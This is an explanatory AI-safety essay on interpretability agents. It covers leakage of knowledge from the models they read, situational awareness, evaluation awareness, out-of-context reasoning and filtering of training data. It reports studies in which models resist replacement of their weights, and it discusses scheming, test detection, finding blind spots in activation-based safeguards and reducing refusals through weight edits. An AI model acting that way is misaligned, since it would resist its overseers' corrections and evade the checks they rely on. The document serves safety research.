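General models improved at many things together, so their exploit scores can't show whether learning to read networks would itself improve exploit skill. The earlier comparison, between a copy of a model trained on interpretability and another trained on ordinary programming, could test this if experimenters added exploit benchmarks and a third copy, trained to read networks using only fixed tools and writing no code. If the third copy also got better at exploits, the habit of guessing and testing would be carrying over from networks to software. If only the copies that wrote code improved, programming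 would be the likely cause. The second result seems more likely, because exploit skill has risen along with coding skill. All three copies would need to start with enough programming skill for the benchmarks to detect a difference.

Even an interpreter that knew nothing about software could be dangerous to other neural networks. Someone with access to a model's weights could make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, with the same method Astra used to reduce Qwen's looping. An expert interpreter would also be well placed to work out what an activation-reading safeguard, like the one on Opus 5, fails to detect. A developer can try to keep knowledge of software exploits out of an interpreter, but attacks on networks draw on the skill it is meant to have.

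## What an interpreter learns from the models it reads, including about itself

Suppose a developer builds an interpreter that knows no geography, then has it read a language model whose weights encode many facts about cities and states. The model's activations show which of these facts it is using on a particular text. To report the facts accurately, the interpreter must have them in its working context, meaning the text and numbers it can draw on during a job. If it reports that certain neurons supply "Texas" whenever the input mentions Dallas, it now knows that Dallas and Texas are connected. If this "leak argument" is right, an interpreter can't report accurately on language models without learning some of the facts they encode.

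The forum essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* describes an extreme version of the leak, and welcomes it. The essay argues that a very capable AI would store its world-model, the part that represents what it knows, in one consistent format, because its planning and other processes would all need to use it. Anyone who worked out the format could read everything in the world-model at once, instead of feature by feature. If the AI knew a lot about itself, they could read that too.

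Current models seem less orderly. In the essay's example, researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then wrote about the tower as if it stood there, but didn't mention the tower when writing about Rome. An interpreter that reads one circuit may therefore learn a fact in only one direction.

Still, an interpreter can pick up some facts from the model it reads. The activation oracles described earlier could sometimes name an invented person's favourite food, although they had never learned anything about that person.

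### What is left after the job

Reading a network doesn't change the interpreter's own weights, so if the developer deletes the working context at the end of each job, the interpreter loses whatever it learned. But it could still use a fact to do harm before the job ends. For example, an interpreter that finds a working exploit in a subject model could use it, if it has the tools.

The facts last longer if the interpreter keeps notes, as it would probably need to on a long project. They become permanent if the developer later trains the interpreter on its own best reports, an obvious way to improve it. A cautious developer would remove the names from those reports before training.

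How much of a subject model's knowledge an interpreter picks up depends on how much of the model it reads. Templeton and colleagues' largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features. A 20-token description of each would take 680 million tokens. Llama-3.1-8B's context of 131,072 tokens would hold about 6,500 of these descriptions, or 0.02%. An interpreter that studies one circuit picks up only the few facts that the circuit handles. To absorb most of a model's knowledge, an interpreter would need to store its results and search them later. A developer could keep the results in a database that only people can search, but the interpreter would then have trouble building on its earlier findings.

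An interpreter also learns less if it gives only structural accounts. If it sees every word as a number, it might report that token 4,102 leads to token 977 through a certain group of neurons, without learning the fact about Texas that this link represents. This protection is weak, because the list that matches tokens to words would turn thousands of these findings into facts at once. The developer would have to keep that list secret.

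*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) suggests a compromise. Its method replaces the names of people, places and events with placeholders throughout the training data, so that the model can't connect facts with names. When someone uses the model, a program makes the same replacements in the question and restores the names in the answer. A developer could put a similar program between an interpreter and its subject. The subject would process "Dallas is in", while the interpreter would receive "Place 1 is in" and report that a feature for Place 2 is active. This would hide particular facts, but not knowledge that needs no names, such as how to flatter someone. It would fail for an activation oracle, because the activation could encode the name in a form the program wouldn't catch.

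### Subject models that leak little

The easiest way to prevent a leak is to choose subject models that know little.

| Subject model | What an interpreter could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Networks that add numbers or run compiled programs | Arithmetic and algorithms |
| Game-playing networks | The layout, rules and strategy of a game |
| Protein models | Patterns in proteins, some of them new to biologists |
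| Language models trained on invented facts | What cities and universities are, but nothing about real ones |
| Language models trained on the web | Potentially anything in their training data |

An interpreter would learn almost nothing about people from reading a protein model, so such a model suits a developer who fears manipulation, but a developer who fears biological weapons should be more careful with it. Game-playing networks seem the safest to read of those that do something complicated. Even if an interpreter learned chess ideas from AlphaZero that grandmasters had missed, it would be no better at deceiving anyone.

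Unfortunately, people most want help with the models in the last row. The interpreter is itself a trained neural network, and it learns something about such networks from every model in the table, including the one that adds numbers.

### What situational awareness is

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, define situational awareness by three conditions. A model is situationally aware if:

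1. it knows in technical detail how people develop, test and deploy models like it;
2. it can recognise which of these stages it is in;
3. it knows that all this applies to itself.

They explain the third condition with a story in which Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads a newspaper article about the actor Brad Pitt. He knows some facts about Brad Pitt, but not that he is Brad Pitt. If he reads that Brad Pitt must take medicine every day, he won't look for the medicine. Philosophers call what he lacks self-locating knowledge.

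An expert interpreter must meet much of the first condition to do its job, although it could understand training without knowing how companies test and release models. A developer who wants it to lack situational awareness therefore has to rely mainly on keeping it from meeting the other two conditions.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) treats situational awareness, a model's understanding of the process that trains it, as a requirement for scheming, which means performing well in training in order to gain power later. Before a model has this understanding, training penalises power-seeking goals whenever they lead to worse performance. Afterwards, a model with such goals may hide them. Even delaying situational awareness could therefore be useful, if developers can tell when it arrives.

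### How researchers measure it

The best-known early test is the Situational Awareness Dataset, or SAD, which Laine and colleagues published in 2024. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SAD*, an online guide to the dataset, lists 16 subtasks in seven categories. In one task, a model counts the tokens in a phrase such as "Bramantesque procrastination lit", which has seven. In another, it predicts the first word it would have written in reply to an earlier prompt. Other tasks require it to identify which of two texts it wrote, or to judge whether it would be likely to encounter a given text in a test or in real use.

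*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reused some of these tasks in a broader benchmark for 18 models, the newest from 2025. It also tested 36 engineers, doctoral students and high-school students on a subset of the questions. The median model scored 57.9 out of 100 overall, below all three groups of people, who averaged between 62.7 and 66.7. It beat all three groups only at judging which stage of development a text belongs to. Models may do better at this because they have read far more test questions than people have.

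The meaning of such scores is disputed. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the evidence on situational awareness conflicted. A model that recognises a public benchmark may simply have memorised it. SAD scores also correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so SAD may partly measure general ability. In a 2025 study whose methods the review rates highly, models failed the situational awareness tasks.

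Other researchers look inside the model. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, took 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in a pair resembled "You are talking to a real user:" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They averaged the difference in a model's activations:

*v* = average of (activation on the "user" prompt − activation on the "evaluator" prompt)

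They then scored new prompts by how far their activations point along *v*. If *v* points along (1, 0), an activation of (5, 2) scores 5 and one of (−1, 2) scores −1, so the first looks more like real use. In all six open models they tested, the best layer separated real conversations from test questions with an AUROC above 0.7, meaning that a randomly chosen conversation scored higher than a randomly chosen test question more than 70% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

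At least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions gave no sign that the model thought it was being tested. In the two models whose training stages are public, the signal already existed after pretraining, and fine-tuning strengthened it. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar signal that grew steadily with size across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, so a small interpreter might have a weaker one.

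These signals are weak evidence for Berglund and colleagues' third condition, because a model could represent the difference between an exam question and a chat without connecting that difference to its own situation. The strongest models provide more direct evidence because they sometimes state this connection. Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 could often identify the exact purpose of an alignment test.

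An interpretability agent has more clues about its situation than a chatbot, because it works on a computer with files. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) proposes a test that fits this situation better than SAD does. In one task, a model is given training data or computer logs from pretraining, fine-tuning, testing or deployment, and must identify which stage it is probably in. In another, it must determine whether its surroundings include a script that monitors it.

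### Acting on facts from training documents

A model's training data may describe how people test models, but the test itself rarely mentions those documents. To exploit them, the model has to recall them unprompted and apply them to what it is doing. Berglund and colleagues call this out-of-context reasoning, and they tested it as follows:

1. They invented seven chatbots, each with its own behaviour. One, called Pangolin, answers in German.
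2. They fine-tuned language models on descriptions of the chatbots, with no examples of Pangolin's answers.
3. They asked a model to respond as Pangolin to an ordinary question, such as one about the weather, without mentioning German.

The models failed when each description appeared in only one wording, even if the researchers repeated it many times. With 300 paraphrases of each description, they often succeeded. Rewording just a tenth of the training examples was enough to beat the 2% scored by an untrained GPT-3. Larger models did better. The models also had some success on a harder version that named only Pangolin's maker, which required combining two facts from different documents.

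*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) summarises several later experiments, including one in which a model trained to choose the risky option every time then described itself as risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) asks whether a model can infer a chatbot's identity from its behaviour, using descriptions of chatbots in the model's training data. In one experiment, researchers gradually trained a model to behave like a chatbot called Axolotl and asked it who it was. It identified as Axolotl less often late in this training. The researchers could not tell whether this was evidence against the inference or whether the model had just forgotten the descriptions.

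The facts in these experiments concerned invented characters or simple habits. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, instead taught models facts about what the models themselves are. They fine-tuned five open models on 1,200 short dialogues for each of five answers to what "I" refers to: the model's weights, the process now running, its family of models, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues stated what would end the model's existence but never said this would be bad, and a separate model checked them for any hint of a wish or intention.

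The models acted on what they had learned. When a maintainer proposed replacing the weights and deleting every copy, models that had learned "I am my weights" refused 45 percentage points more often than the originals. Across all five answers and three measures, 72 of 75 comparisons went in the expected direction. A model that identified with its weights became much more protective of them, but mostly no more protective of anything else.

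When told of another deployment with the same weights, context and aims, those models also said it was them 70% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the original models. An interpreter built from the model it interprets might likewise come to regard that model as itself, and would then be poorly placed to report honestly on whether the model should be deleted.

If training documents can have these effects, a developer has to control what an interpreter reads about AI during training. That includes the interpreter's own old reports, if the developer uses them as training data. An interpreter trained on a report that some model behaves differently when it is being tested could learn to do the same.

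### Leaving AI out of the training data

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) examined Pythia, whose training text predates the spread of chatbot transcripts. A small Pythia model called itself an AI only 62 times in 42,500 pieces of text, and on inspection all of these were accidents. OLMo 2, a newer model, was trained on some chatbot transcripts. Before fine-tuning, it wrote about AI in the third person about 17 times as often as it called itself one, and most of the first-person cases came when it was continuing a story about a chatbot. After fine-tuning and the later stages of training, the first person was about twice as common as the third.

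Šekrst also counted phrases in the data. "As an AI language model" never occurs in Pythia's training text and occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in a collection close to OLMo's pretraining text. In the conversations OLMo's developers used for fine-tuning, it occurs roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion tokens. Developers choose those conversations deliberately, so leaving the phrase out would be far easier than filtering the web. However, these models had at most 1.4 billion parameters. A model that never calls itself an AI may also still represent the difference between tests and real use, as Heidari and colleagues' pretrained models did.

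Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the largest experiment on removing text about AI, reported in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they filtered out documents that discussed AI systems or portrayed intelligent machines as evil, which removed 9.3% of the main training data. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. On their main set of questions, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. Guessing would give 50%, so the unfiltered model chose the aligned action only slightly more often than chance. After further training, the filtered model averaged 48% on seven tests of general ability, compared with 49% for the unfiltered one.

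This shows that a developer can remove a lot of text about AI with little loss of general ability. It doesn't show what self-knowledge the filtered model had, because Tice and colleagues deliberately kept basic knowledge of AI, told the models what they were, and measured choices instead of self-knowledge. They have released the models, so someone could test both on SAD's questions about stages.

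Adding invented documents about AI systems that behave well, while keeping the rest of the data, improved behaviour more than filtering did, reducing misaligned choices to 9%. Tice and colleagues still see a use for filtering out certain details, such as how people monitor a model's written reasoning.

The loss may be greater for an interpreter than these general tests suggest. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, considers suppressing what models learn about misaligned AI, but warns that this could make them worse at helping with alignment research, a large part of which is interpretability. An interpreter that had never read about deceptive models might do well on arithmetic circuits but not know what to look for in a suspicious circuit.

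### Could an expert on networks work out that it is one?

Even a perfect filter would not remove the interpreter's own expertise. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue that the rules of logic also apply to oneself, so a system that gets better at reasoning gets better at reasoning about its own situation. In one of their examples, a system starts from the premise that systems trained on human feedback give answers people like, notices that its own answers are of that kind, and concludes that it was probably trained on human feedback.

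Sahoo and colleagues present this as a deduction, but it is a guess, because a system might give such answers for another reason. They report no experiments, and their formal argument assumes that the model already has some facts about itself to reason from. A decompiler that turns weights into short programs has none, and it has no way to ask the question. An interpreter that holds conversations or plans experiments has more facts to use. It can see that it receives and produces tokens, that it can take in only a limited amount at once, and that it repeats certain mistakes.

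Knowing nothing about people could even make it easier for an interpreter to infer that it is a network. A model trained on human writing has an obvious alternative, that the speaker is a person. When Šekrst asked the finished OLMo model to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day, with walks by the river and birdsong, in 24 of 25 attempts. If networks are the only things an interpreter knows of that turn inputs into answers, it is likely to conclude that it is one, provided it considers the question at all.

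Knowing that much would answer some questions about itself and leave others open.

| Question | What expertise offers |
|---|---|
| Am I a trained network? | A good guess |
| What faults am I likely to have? | What is known about networks in general |
| What was I trained on? | Hints from which tasks are easy, and more if it can read its own weights |
| Who runs me, and where? | Nothing |
| Is this a test? | Nothing directly, but the networks it receives may give clues |

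General knowledge may be about as good as self-knowledge for predicting a model's likely faults. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked 12 models to predict how often they would do things like give in to a user who wrongly disagrees. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at only 0.24 on average. The correlation was 0.28 when they were asked instead about "capable AI agents in general". Asking a model about itself mainly made its answers more flattering. So an interpreter with a good theory of networks might predict its own behaviour as well as these models did, without knowing which network it is.

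General knowledge helps a model much less in working out its own name. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers asked a version of GPT-4o a question that wrongly implied it was Claude, and it routinely replied that it was "based on Claude 2.0". Its training data included plenty about both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but nothing in the conversation showed which one it was. An interpreter trained on nothing about either company would have even less information to work from, unless a file name or subject model supplied the name.

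The most worrying question is whether the interpreter can tell when it is being tested, because it could learn this from its work. A developer can check its answers only on networks whose workings are already known, and many of these come from a compiler, which sets most of their weights to zero. An interpreter could easily learn that its answers get checked when the weights are mostly zeros, without knowing anything about companies or audits. To prevent this, the developer could train ordinary-looking language models on planted facts and mix them in with the real work.

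An interpreter would learn the most from reading chatbots. A chatbot's weights encode the fact that it is an AI, which it learned in fine-tuning, and may also encode who made it. An interpreter asked to find the direction that separates tests from real use has to learn that people test models and that models can sometimes detect this. Replacing names with placeholders would hide who made the chatbot, but the interpreter would still learn that people test models.

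A version of the Pangolin experiment could test whether an interpreter applies such knowledge to itself. The developer would add many paraphrases of an invented fact to the training data of a 24-layer interpreter, for example that networks with 24 layers end every report with a zero. If the interpreter starts adding zeros, and an otherwise identical one trained on the same claim about 30-layer networks does not, it has probably recognised itself in the description. Running the test with an empty context and then with the interpreter's notes from reading chatbots could show whether that work had made a difference. A failure would be weaker evidence than a success, since an interpreter could know what it is without knowing how many layers it has.
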